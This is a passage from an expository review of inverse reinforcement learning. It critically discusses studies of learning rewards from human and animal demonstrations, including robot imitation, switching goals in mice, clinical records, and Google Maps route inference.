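|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Move a can to another bin | 95.3 | 86.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Put a square nut on a rod | 78.7 | 52.7 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17.3 | 11.3 | 71.3 | 65.3 |

The mixed data gave worse results on the harder tasks despite including 100 more demonstrations. The operators' skill had a larger effect when Mandlekar and colleagues compared equal amounts of data. With 100 demonstrations of the nut task, the network without memory succeeded 58.7% of the time after learning from the two best operators and 22.0% after learning from the two worst. The network with memory succeeded 66.0% and 39.3% of the time, respectively.

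Poor demonstrations sometimes improved performance. Adding the worst operators' 100 demonstrations to the best operators' 100 lowered the success rate from 58.7% to 46.7% for the network without memory, but raised it from 66.0% to 73.3% for the network with memory. This may be because memory lets a network continue in the style of one operator instead of averaging several.

The benefit of memory is hard to reconcile with the three standard demonstrator models in IRL, which assume that the probability of an action depends only on the current state. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that people's actions also depend on what they did earlier and on the device they are using.

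None of the algorithms in this study infers a reward, so the study bears on IRL only indirectly, but it shows that having the reward is not enough to learn well from human data. Some of the algorithms were *offline reinforcement learning* methods, which receive recorded actions and a reward, in this case for completing the task. One of them, BCQ, did better than the copying network without memory on machine-generated recordings of the can task (75.3% against 64.7%) but worse on the six operators' recordings (62.7% against 86.0%).

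In a further test, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure, tossing the can out of the bin, from each of 100 starting positions. Although the reward marked which attempts had succeeded, BCQ reached only 44.7% and another offline method, CQL, 6.0%. The copying network with memory, which did not use the reward, reached 70.0%.

### Synthetic demonstrations as a substitute

Researchers often test imitation methods on demonstrations by trained programs because these are easy to produce. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) asked whether the conclusions also hold for demonstrations by people. They trained more than 500,000 agents with many variants of *adversarial imitation learning*. In this method, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator, and the agent receives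 a reward based on this probability. The agent learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator can't distinguish from the demonstrations. This reward keeps changing as the agent improves, unlike the reward in ordinary IRL.

Two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, had both human and synthetic demonstrations. The best reward formula was ln D − ln(1 − D) with synthetic demonstrations and −ln(1 − D) with human ones. Giving the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as the states helped in most tasks with synthetic demonstrations but hurt performance with human ones. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators and stronger measures against overfitting.

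Orsini and colleagues attribute these differences to how people behave. A person may sit idle while thinking, so doing nothing can be the most common recorded action in a state. People also decided when they had finished, whereas the agent had to continue for exactly 200 steps. Once the door is open, the agent must fill the remaining time with steps that no person recorded.

If D is 0.01 for such a step, the first formula gives a reward of −4.6 and the second gives 0.01. If D falls to 0.0001, the rewards are −9.2 and 0.0001. The first formula therefore penalizes the agent heavily for a difference it can't avoid. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is why the second works better with human demonstrations, but they caution against generalizing from two tasks. Still, their result is a reason to distrust rankings of imitation methods based only on synthetic demonstrators.

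*SynthDemo-RL* (2026) found that a robot-control model learned much better from human demonstrations than from computer-generated ones. The study fine-tuned the same vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on each kind of data, with equal numbers of episodes and the same training budget. The model trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 97.7% of attempts on average across three groups of tasks, compared with 56.7% for the model trained on generated ones, even though the generated set contained only successful episodes.

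A lack of variety does not seem to explain the gap, since the generated episodes in one group of tasks were about as varied as the human ones. However, their movements differed in ways that selecting demonstrations by success alone misses. In two groups, the generated episodes progressed less steadily than the human ones but ended at a similar point, according to a reward model that estimates progress from video. The generated commands also often reached the controller's limits. They stopped doing so when the researchers capped speed and rotation at the levels measured in people, and the model before fine-tuning then predicted the new movements slightly better than human ones.

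### Information missing from the record

An expert's decisions can look inconsistent because the record omits the reason for them. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine. Doctors always give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the record omits blood pressure, an observer sees similar patients receive B 75% of the time and A 25%. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the observer infers that B is better for every patient by ln 3, or about 1.1, and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, even though every decision was right.

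Benac and colleagues ask how much the reward would have to vary between patients for the recorded decisions to look optimal. Their method first applies maximum causal entropy IRL to the record and finds one reward r(x,a) for all episodes, where x is the recorded part of the state. It then freezes this reward and adds an adjustment for each episode n:

r_n(x,a) = r(x,a) + Σ z_{n,k,a} · exp(−‖x − μ_k‖² / 2σ²)

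The sum runs over a set of points μ_k in the space of recorded states. Each number z_{n,k,a} raises or lowers the reward for action a near μ_k, and σ determines how far the effect reaches. The method searches for small adjustments that make the expert's actions probable. The sum of the absolute values of an episode's adjustments measures how much information may be missing.

This size is meaningful only if the form of the adjustments is fixed. If the method could also multiply z by a free weight, it could make z arbitrarily small by increasing the weight. Freezing the shared reward is also important because the adjustments then account only for what the recorded variables could not explain.

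Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, a simulator of cancer treatment and real records of low blood pressure in intensive care. In the navigation tasks, the expert had a hidden signal that said whether to turn left or right at certain places, and the accuracy figures cover only those places. All accuracies are percentages of actions predicted correctly:

| Task and recorded information | Ordinary IRL | With adjustments | Average size |
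|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns with one signal | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns with separate signals | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer, all but one weak variable | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer, time and two tissue measures | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Cancer, time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded variables | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
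| Intensive care, time and weak variables | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

The sizes of the adjustments match what the researchers had hidden. Adding a second turn did not increase the size if the same signal governed both turns, but more than doubled it if each turn had its own signal. In intensive care, adding variables that contain little information about treatment hardly changed the size, while adding all 14 clinical variables cut it by more than half.

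The gains in accuracy are less impressive, because the method could set 120 numbers for each patient's stay in the intensive care data, one for each of four possible actions at each of 30 points. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that large enough adjustments could encode the entire sequence of treatments. They penalise large adjustments to discourage this, but some improvement in accuracy was almost inevitable.

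The method also can't distinguish missing information from bad decisions. Benac and colleagues assume that clinicians are close to optimal, so they attribute whatever the shared reward fails to explain to something missing from the record. But a doctor who misread a chart or preferred a different drug would also need an adjustment. The 5.63 that remains when every recorded variable is included may reflect bedside assessments, as Benac and colleagues suggest, or error. The method is useful for showing that a data set is too thin to judge the people in it, but it can't show that they made no mistakes.

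### When the demonstrator is teaching

Someone who knows that a robot is watching may demonstrate a task to teach the robot rather than to do the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this situation in 2016 as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game in which a person and a robot share a payoff but only the person knows the reward. If the person demonstrates first and the robot acts afterwards, the payoff is the return that the robot earns. The person should therefore choose the demonstration that leads the robot to act best, even if it isn't the best way to do the task.

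*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the difference between doing a task and teaching it. In its example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, both routes are equally good for the person. A *literal* person, who just does the task, takes each route half the time. A *pedagogic* person, who is teaching, always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

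If a robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed and then sees the person take the pavement, its new estimate depends on whether it assumes that the person is teaching. A literal robot assumes that the person is just doing the task and lowers the probability to one third. A pedagogic robot assumes that the person is teaching and lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. The pedagogic robot may therefore be certain of something false if the person was not teaching, whereas a literal robot watching a teacher is only less confident than it could be.

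Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in every game with a shared payoff. Let U be the payoff for a given person and robot. Then

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because the pedagogic person changes their behaviour to help a literal robot. The proof still holds if people teach imperfectly, as long as trying to teach does not make the literal robot do worse.

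They then checked the ranking on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people recruited online moved through small grids. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, which gives eight possible rewards. Some participants earned a bonus only for their own points, while others also earned one for the points of a learner who would watch their demonstration. The second group more often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles, which wastes steps but shows the learner which tiles are safe.

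Milli and Dragan measured how often a robot's best guess was the true reward. As the proof predicts, a pedagogic robot watching someone who was just doing the task did significantly worse than a literal robot watching a teacher. But when people were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. This difference was not statistically significant, and the pedagogic robot did better when simulated teachers followed its model exactly.

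Real teachers were less consistent than the model. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mix explains only part of the result. The pedagogic robot still beat the literal one in the simulation, so people evidently departed from the model in other ways too.

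### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to fix the pedagogic robot by giving it a model that mixed teaching with ordinary performance. The mixture predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve.

They show with a small example that a better predictor can lead to worse inferences. In this example, with labels added here, three people have reward A, and two of them take the left route and one the middle. Six people have reward B, and two of them take the middle route and four the right. One model predicts exactly these proportions. Another is less accurate because it predicts that people with reward B take the middle route two thirds of the time.

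Only the middle route leaves any doubt about the reward. An observer who initially considers A and B equally likely sees someone take this route. With the accurate model, the observer still gives B a probability of 50%. With the inaccurate model, the probability rises to two thirds, which is correct because two of the three people on the middle route have reward B. The accurate model does worse here because the observer's prior is wrong. B is twice as common as A, and the inaccurate model's error happens to offset this mistake. With the correct prior, the accurate model would do better.

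This result doesn't contradict the Lunar Lander experiment. Hong and colleagues moved their model directly towards the demonstrator's own policy, and a model that reaches that policy has no error left. Milli and Dragan's mixture fitted people better but was still wrong about them, and the remaining errors could be the ones that matter for the reward. Anyone modelling real people is in the same situation as Milli and Dragan.

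### Stand-ins for the true reward

Milli and Dragan could count correct guesses because the experimenters had assigned the reward, but participants may not have fully adopted it. Each point was worth two cents, so a dangerous tile cost only four cents, and a participant in a hurry might sensibly have walked across it.

In the door task that Orsini and colleagues used, the score is highest when the door is fully open, but people sometimes stopped a little earlier. An agent that had learned exactly what those people wanted would score lower for stopping early. Orsini and colleagues still consider the score a reasonable measure of quality, which is probably true for this task.

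Success rates have a similar limitation, since they record whether a can ends up in the right bin but not how roughly the arm handled it. The rates for the simulated manipulation tasks are also optimistic, because Mandlekar and colleagues tested each network repeatedly during training and reported its best result. Choosing the version with the lowest prediction error on held-out data, or taking the last one, instead lowered success by 10% to 100%. On a real arm, where they tested only the final version, the network with memory moved the can in 73.3% of attempts and completed the hardest task, assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, in 3.3%.

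For the intensive care records, rewards are scored by agreement with the clinicians, so a reward that reproduced every recorded treatment would score 100% whether or not the treatments helped the patients.

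## Behavioural records in which goals switch

A mouse left alone for hours will drink, explore and return home, so a record of its behaviour probably reflects several goals. Fitting a single reward to that record risks the pooling error described earlier, in which an animal with strong preferences looked indifferent. Several groups have therefore fitted rewards that change over time, and most of these groups used recordings that Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021.

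Rosenberg and colleagues let two groups of ten mice move through a dark labyrinth of 127 nodes for seven hours. They restricted one group's water beforehand, and for these mice a port at one of the dead ends released a drink of water at most once every 90 seconds. The other group was not short of water and had no access to a port.

### Goals that drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, write the reward at node s and time t as

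r_t(s) = α₁,ₜ u₁(s) + α₂,ₜ u₂(s) + …

Each u is a *goal map*, which assigns a fixed reward to every node, and each α is the weight of that map at time t. For a trajectory of 20 steps, two maps and their weights require 294 numbers, whereas a separate reward for every node at every step would require 2,540. The weights follow a random walk with small increments, so sudden jumps are unlikely. The mouse chooses its moves according to the entropy model.

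The fitting alternates between two steps. The algorithm adjusts the maps to make the recorded moves more probable while holding the weights fixed, then adjusts the weights while holding the maps fixed. Ashwood and colleagues chose the number of maps by how well the model predicted trajectories left out of the fitting.

A clustering algorithm first selected similar trajectories, leaving 200 from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others. Two maps were enough for the thirsty mice, one rewarding the water port and the other rewarding the entrance, or "home". The water map's weight was high when a mouse entered and then fell, and after about six seconds home was worth more than water. The other group also had a home map whose weight rose with time, but its second map rewarded many nodes throughout the maze and penalised staying at home. In both groups, the model predicted held-out moves much better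 than two methods with a fixed reward.

Ashwood and colleagues attribute the fall in the water weight to satiation and fatigue, but the port's timer could also explain it. The dead ends are six moves from the centre of the maze, so a mouse making one move per second would reach one at about the time the inferred reward switches. After a drink, the port stays empty for 90 seconds, longer than the selected trajectories last, so even a mouse that was still thirsty would have reason to leave. The model's state contains only the mouse's position, so the model can represent an empty port only as a loss of interest in water.

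Comparing the two groups doesn't settle this, because they differed both in thirst and in whether they had a port. All trajectories in a group also share the same weights, so the fitted weights could drift smoothly even if each mouse's goal changed abruptly, for example if half the mice turned for home at four seconds and the other half at eight.

### Goals that jump

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that goals change in jumps. At every step the animal has one of K hidden *intentions*, each with its own reward, and acts Boltzmann-rationally for that reward. The probability of switching to another intention depends only on the present one. The observer sees neither the intentions nor the rewards, and estimates both by a procedure called *expectation–maximisation*:

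1. Start with K initial rewards and a probability of about 95% that an intention persists from one step to the next.
2. Compute the Boltzmann-rational policy for each reward.
3. For every recorded step, use the actions before and after it to compute the probability that each intention was active.
4. Update the starting and switching probabilities to match these estimates.
5. For each intention, draw a sample of the recorded steps, including each step with the probability found in step 3, and infer a new reward from the sample.
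6. Go back to step 2 until the procedure meets a stopping rule.

Suppose the animal from the pooling example, which chose correctly between water and nest 95% of the time, keeps its intention with probability 95% at each step. If one nest choice interrupts a long run of water choices, a slip is 19 times as likely as a switch to the other intention and back. With two nest choices in a row, two slips are as likely as a switch and back. With three, a switch and back is 19 times as likely as three slips.

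Zhu and colleagues fitted their model to the trajectories that Ashwood and colleagues had selected. They chose the number of intentions with the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters, and found two in each group of mice. They named these intentions "thirsty" and "tired" for the mice with restricted water, and "exploring" and "tired" for the other group. The model predicted held-out moves better than drifting goal maps did, so they conclude that jumps between intentions may describe the mice better than drift.

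However, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of jumps. In a simulated grid, their method beat the drifting model even when both had just one intention, so part of its advantage came from how it infers rewards. They also ran the fitting ten times from different starting values and kept the run with the best score on the held-out data, which makes that score somewhat optimistic.

The improvement over a single reward is more informative. In this method a reward can depend on both the node and the action, so one reward can reproduce any policy that stays the same over time. If one reward still predicts much worse than two, the mice probably act differently at the same node on different occasions. Something other than position must then affect their choices, but it need not be a goal.

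*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) again uses weights that vary over time. It describes behaviour as a changing mixture of reusable motifs and calculates a time-varying reward from the mixture. This calculation is tractable only with discrete states, so the paper checks its inferred rewards in discrete experiments, although it also models freely moving mice.

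Some methods allow the intention to differ between recordings but not to change within one. Zhu and colleagues include in this group *Dealing with Multiple Experts and Non-Stationarity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Likmeta and colleagues, 2021), which applies IRL to real-life problems. These methods alternate between grouping whole demonstrations by intention and inferring a reward for each group. They could separate a commuter's hurried weekday drives from relaxed weekend ones. But if the commuter learned halfway through a drive that a meeting was cancelled, the methods would still fit a single reward to the whole drive.

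### Strategies in a task with one goal

Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The water switched to the other spout once a mouse had completed at least 20 trials and chosen correctly in 75% of the last 15. The data covered 64 sessions of about 87 trials each.

This time the state included the mouse's last three choices and their outcomes. Even with this history, models with several intentions predicted held-out choices substantially better than a single reward. The information criterion supported either two or three intentions, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically:

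| Intention | Typical behaviour | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stay after water, switch after an error | 86% |
| Disengaged | Stay after water, choose at random after an error | 64% |
| Exploration | Switch whatever happened | 56% |

A thirsty mouse presumably wants water throughout this task, so the three intentions look more like strategies than goals. "Exploration" occurs mainly just after the spouts swap, when a mouse with a constant goal has to relearn where the water is.

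A longer memory could also look like a change of intention. Predictions were best with a history of three trials, but this may be due as much to the amount of data as to the mice's memory. Three trials give 64 possible histories and five give 1,024, while the record has only about 5,600 trials. If mice sense from the last 20 trials that a swap is due, a model with a three-trial memory may represent this longer memory as a hidden intention.

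### Models with memory

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) added memory to the labyrinth model by making the probability of switching depend on where the mouse is and allowing the reward to depend on the previous node as well as the current one. They used 238 trajectories of 500 steps each, without first selecting similar ones.

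Ke and colleagues' main model has three modes, which they call water, home and explore. Adding a fourth mostly split "explore" into two similar modes. In the explore mode, going to the water port from elsewhere has a reward of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the mouse is already at the port, staying has a reward of 0.4 and leaving has a reward of 1.0, which makes sense if the port has just run dry. They found this pattern without giving the model the port's location.

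Both kinds of memory improved predictions on held-out data. The full model also removed many rapid switches that appeared in the simpler versions, so some of those switches probably made up for missing memory. Histories of three and four nodes improved predictions further but hardly changed where the modes began and ended. Ke and colleagues' comparison includes no model with memory and a single reward, so it does not show how much of the improvement requires goals to switch.

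In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) use a neural network to determine how much history matters. The network processes the states and actions in order, keeps a running summary and gives each intention a weight at every step. They again fit the model by alternating between estimating the intentions and inferring a reward for each.

They tested the model on the 238 labyrinth trajectories and on recordings of people steering a robot arm. For the robot data, they grouped camera images into 2,048 states and movements into 32 actions. The table gives the held-out log-likelihood, where higher (less negative) is better:

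| Number of rewards | Labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 |
| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 |

If these are natural logarithms per step, the typical probability of the mouse's actual move rises from 42% with one reward to 52% with three. Ke and colleagues' model scored −0.73 on the same data, which is 48% by the same conversion.

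These scores may not measure prediction, though, because the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse has just taken. Suppose one reward makes a left turn almost certain at a junction and another makes a right turn almost certain. If the mouse turns left, the network can put all its weight on the first reward, and the model then gives the left turn a probability close to 1 without having predicted it. This could also help explain why the scores keep rising with the number of rewards. A fair test would compute the weights from earlier steps only.

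The choice of network matters too. With three intentions in the labyrinth, replacing the recurrent network with a Transformer gave a score of −0.871, the same as with a single reward. However, Sheng and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that all three of their architectures improve as intentions are added.

Sheng and colleagues chose three intentions for the labyrinth, matching the modes that Ke and colleagues had found. For the robot they chose four (approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling), because with more the segments became too short to interpret. The segments have sharp boundaries and look similar with different objects. But a person who wants to put a cup on a shelf has the same goal while approaching, grasping and carrying it. If the state reliably recorded whether the gripper held the cup, one fixed reward might explain all these phases.

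### Separating changing goals from learning and missing information

A model with several rewards may predict behaviour better because the animal's goals change, because the animal is learning or because the state leaves out something the animal responds to. Testing on held-out trajectories guards against overfitting, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, because all three can produce patterns that recur in those trajectories, especially when they come from the same mice. Holding out whole animals would test more strictly whether a pattern is general, but it wouldn't identify the cause either.

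Learning is the easiest of the three to check in the labyrinth. According to Ke and colleagues, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the mice began taking the best route to the water within the first hour. Analysts can drop the early part of the record, and Ashwood and colleagues left out roughly the first 25 trajectories of each mouse. Learning alone also can't easily explain modes that alternate throughout the night, because a mouse that has learned the way to the water shouldn't forget it a few minutes later.

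Researchers can test for missing information by giving a fixed reward a richer state. For the labyrinth, the state could include the last few nodes the mouse visited and the time since its last drink. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer rewards of this kind from behaviour. They use a *reward machine*, which has a small set of memory states. Events move the machine between states, and its current state determines which reward applies. A machine for the labyrinth could have one state for a full port and another for an empty one. A drink would move it to "empty", and 90 seconds later it would return to "full".

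If such a model predicted held-out moves as well as a model with hidden intentions, we would not need to assume that the mouse's goals had changed. If it predicted them less well, the cause could still be a variable that nobody had included. A fair comparison would also give both models the same history. Of the studies here, Zhu and colleagues' spout experiment comes closest, because it used the same three-trial history with one reward and with several.

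Hunger and thirst are harder to include because an observer can't infer them from a mouse's position, but an experimenter can change them. One experiment would give some mice a drink before they enter the maze, with the port working as usual. If these mice spent less time in the "water" mode than thirsty ones, thirst would be the likely cause, since the port was the same for both groups. A second experiment would remove the 90-second limit. If thirsty mice then stayed at the port for several drinks, the empty port would explain much of their earlier switch towards home.

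Even a clear effect of thirst could be treated either as a change of reward or as part of the state. If thirst can be measured, including it in the state is more useful for predicting behaviour, because we can then also predict when the goal will next switch.

### Dopamine as an outside check

The labyrinth studies give good evidence that a single reward based on position predicts the behaviour of mice poorly. The modes they recover describe behaviour, and giving them names such as "thirsty" doesn't confirm them. Confirming them requires a measurement that the model didn't use, such as dopamine activity in the brain, which is related to reward.

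Ke and colleagues applied their method to recordings of mice wandering through an empty arena, in which other researchers had also measured dopamine. The data consisted of 159 sequences of 300 behaviours such as grooming, sniffing and pausing. Models with several modes again predicted better than a model with one reward, but this time letting the reward depend on the previous behaviour made predictions worse. The best model had five modes. Modes that favoured pausing became more common later in the recordings. This agrees with an earlier finding that the mice slowed down over time, but that finding came from the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

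The correlations between the inferred rewards and dopamine in the five modes were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analysed 159 sequences from the same experiment with a method that estimates how rewards vary around their average instead of dividing the record into modes. Its average rewards correlated at about 0.3 with average dopamine, compared with a mean correlation of 0.27 across the five modes. The two studies prepared the data differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that switching rewards match dopamine better overall. A correlation within a mode also can't confirm when that mode began. To confirm the timing, researchers would need a signal that changes at the inferred switches and not at other times.

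## Deployed systems and the adjustments people make to them

The rewards inferred for mice in a labyrinth only had to describe behaviour, but when a company builds an inferred reward into a product, the product uses it to choose actions, including in situations the demonstrations barely cover. The company's engineers can intervene when the results look wrong.

### Route preferences in Google Maps

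Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used IRL to recommend routes. They believed theirs was the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting at the time. Each state is a road segment, each action is a turn onto the next segment, and the network has about 200 million states. All rewards are zero or negative, so they work as penalties, and the best route is the one with the lowest total penalty.

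The demonstrations were anonymised trips by people who had navigation switched on. Barnes and colleagues discarded trips with loops, poor GPS quality or unusual length, and relied on experts who had curated routing data for at least five years. They used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, all from a two-week period. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 road segments.

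Inferring a reward has a practical advantage over copying drivers' turns here, because the right turns depend on the destination, which changes from request to request. A road segment's reward is the same wherever the driver is going, so the company can compute all the rewards in advance, store them and use a fast route-finding algorithm to answer each request.

Training is expensive because each update of the costs requires a new prediction of what drivers would do. If drivers are flawless, the prediction is simply the best route. The maximum-entropy model has to take every possible route into account. Barnes and colleagues combined the two in a method called *receding horizon inverse planning* (RHIP), which uses the expensive model only for the next H turns:

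1. Find the best route to the destination from every segment under the current costs.
2. Work backwards H times from these values, each time replacing a segment's value with the softened maximum over the turns available there.
3. Predict that a driver chooses the next H turns with the resulting probabilities and then follows the best route.
4. Make this prediction from each point along a recorded trip and compare it with what the driver did.
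5. Lower the cost of segments that drivers use more than predicted, raise the cost of those they use less, and start again with other trips.

The modeled driver is flawless when H = 0 and Boltzmann-rational when H = 1. With unlimited H, the method becomes maximum-entropy IRL. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two routes follow the same stretch of road until they fork. Once H is large enough to include that fork, the predicted share of drivers on the common stretch rises from half to two thirds.

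RHIP gave the most accurate routes with H = 10, and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all routes within some distance and approximate beyond it. The evidence for this is weak, since RHIP beat the next-best method by only 0.2 percentage points for cars (p = 0.051) and for two-wheelers such as mopeds (p = 0.122).

### What the improvement in route quality measures

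Barnes and colleagues counted a recommended route as correct only if it matched the driven route exactly. They tuned the method in nine metropolitan areas before training a worldwide version for cars. The table gives the percentage of exact matches on held-out trips:

| Costs | Cars, worldwide | Cars, nine areas | Two-wheelers, nine areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 38.9 | 40.3 | 45.1 |
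| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.8 | 42.7 | 44.8 |
| RHIP with weights on features | – | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| RHIP with one adjustment per segment | – | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| RHIP with a neural network and one adjustment per segment | 49.6 | 50.3 | 55.6 |

The reported improvements of 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers are relative to the hand-tuned penalties, which covered things like U-turns and unpaved roads. They amount to about 7 and 11 percentage points. The figure for two-wheelers comes from the nine areas only. Partial overlap improved less. For cars worldwide, the segments shared by the recommended and driven routes rose from 69.1% to 72.1% of all segments in either route.

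The adjustments to individual segments, on their own, account for 86% of the improvement over hand-tuned penalties in the nine areas, for both cars and two-wheelers. Barnes and colleagues found that these adjustments tend to reveal errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because it has a gate, but the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive adjustment that cancelled the penalty. In Spokane, the map showed a stretch of road as open to cars although flexible posts blocked it, and the model learned a large negative adjustment.

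These corrections improve the routes, but they don't reflect drivers' preferences. Drivers in Spokane avoid that stretch of road because they can't use it, not because they dislike it. The learned reward therefore combines drivers' preferences with corrections for map errors, and if someone later fixed the map, the reward for the Nottingham road would be too high.

The demonstrations also partly reflect the platform's choices. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, objects that a platform selected the observed routes, so they may not reveal what the population prefers. A driver who follows the app's directions may be choosing among the few routes on the screen, while the demonstrator model assumes a choice among all routes. The evaluation has the same bias, because a method can score well by reproducing old recommendations. The review also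 points out that outsiders can't check the evaluation, since the data are proprietary. Barnes and colleagues accept that, even with their data cleaning, the system will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences.

Several ways of reducing computation did not work. Barnes and colleagues rejected learning to choose among the roughly five routes that the Maps service already returns, because the route people took is often not among them. They also rejected training in one region and using the result worldwide, because the rewards were less accurate outside the region where they were trained. Of two alternative ways to compute the maximum-entropy model, one was numerically unstable and the other was no faster on networks of more than about 10,000 nodes.

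Maximum-entropy training could break down when costs came close to zero, because the model gives some probability to every route, however long. If every junction has three exits and each step costs c, there are 3ⁿ routes of n steps, each with weight exp(−cn), so their combined weight is (3 · exp(−c))ⁿ. This shrinks as n grows only if c is greater than ln 3, or about 1.1. Below that, longer routes together outweigh shorter ones, and the predicted driver never arrives. Barnes and colleagues controlled the problem with carefully chosen starting values, learning rates and stopping rules, but RHIP with a finite H doesn't have this problem.

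### Later large-scale uses

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of ways to infer preferences from behaviour, lists other large-scale applications, including taxi trajectories and readers' decisions to continue a serialised story. As the survey describes them, these are studies of behaviour, not services that act on the inferred reward.

*ALIGN-HOLD* (2026) comes closer to a deployment, describing a production-scale system for the ride-hailing company DiDi that controls when to hold back a match between a passenger and a driver. Its designers replaced a handcrafted reward with one learned from behaviour in the marketplace. The system isn't IRL in the usual sense, because it converts this behaviour into preferences between outcomes and learns from those comparisons. It also discards feedback that doesn't reliably show a preference.

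### Where people still intervene

People still decide much of an IRL system, as a smaller example shows. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) presents a planner that lets two small vehicles travel next to each other. For each recorded instant, the planner generates possible movements over the next three seconds. The movement closest to what the driver did counts as the driver's choice, and maximum-entropy IRL finds the feature weights that make these choices most likely. The researchers fitted the weights to nine pairs of drivers and tested them on a tenth, repeating this until each pair had been held out. The held-out drivers' choices had an average rank of 0.898 among the candidates, where 1 is the best and 0.5 is chance.

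The researchers chose the features, as Barnes and colleagues did for road segments, and IRL set only their weights. The choice of features matters less with a more flexible reward, because an adjustment for each road segment can capture pleasant scenery that nobody recorded. But a fixed adjustment can't capture conditions that change. One of the largest adjustments in Syracuse was for a road that is occasionally closed, and no single number is right for both open and closed days. Better inference can't fix this if the data doesn't show when the road was closed.

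Researchers also had to choose how to model the demonstrator. Barnes and colleagues tried several horizons and noise levels and kept those that predicted drivers best. A computer can automate this search, but researchers can't tell from better predictions whether a habit is a preference or a mistake. For the side-by-side vehicles, the researchers computed the features from the partner's recorded future movements, so that errors in a model of the partner would not distort the weights. This in effect assumes that the drivers anticipated their partners perfectly, though they couldn't see the future.

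Filtering depends on similar judgements, because a trip with a loop may contain a wrong turn, a search for parking or a drive for pleasure. An IRL method with a good model of wrong turns could keep all these trips and give each the right weight, but someone would still have to supply that model. The side-by-side study also drew a quarter of its 900 samples from moments when the vehicle was moving slower than 0.6 metres per second, and a different proportion would have changed how much slow driving counted.

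Designers also have to decide how far ahead the agent should look. Barnes and colleagues used no discounting, which is reasonable for a trip that ends, but they had to keep every reward at zero or below. Otherwise, driving in circles over a segment with a positive reward would beat any route to the destination. The side-by-side planner plans only three seconds ahead, so it can't distinguish movements that differ only after four seconds. Even a small error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong, so fitting the discount factor to the same behaviour used to infer the reward isn't a safe substitute for outside knowledge.

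Hard constraints keep a system from learning bad habits. If many drivers make an illegal turn, IRL will learn to favor the turn unless a constraint rules it out. The Nottingham gate shows the opposite problem, a mistaken restriction that drivers were right to ignore. But the same method would also send traffic down a road that really is private if enough people trespassed on it. Better inference can flag a conflict between a restriction and what drivers do, but someone has to find out whether the road is private.

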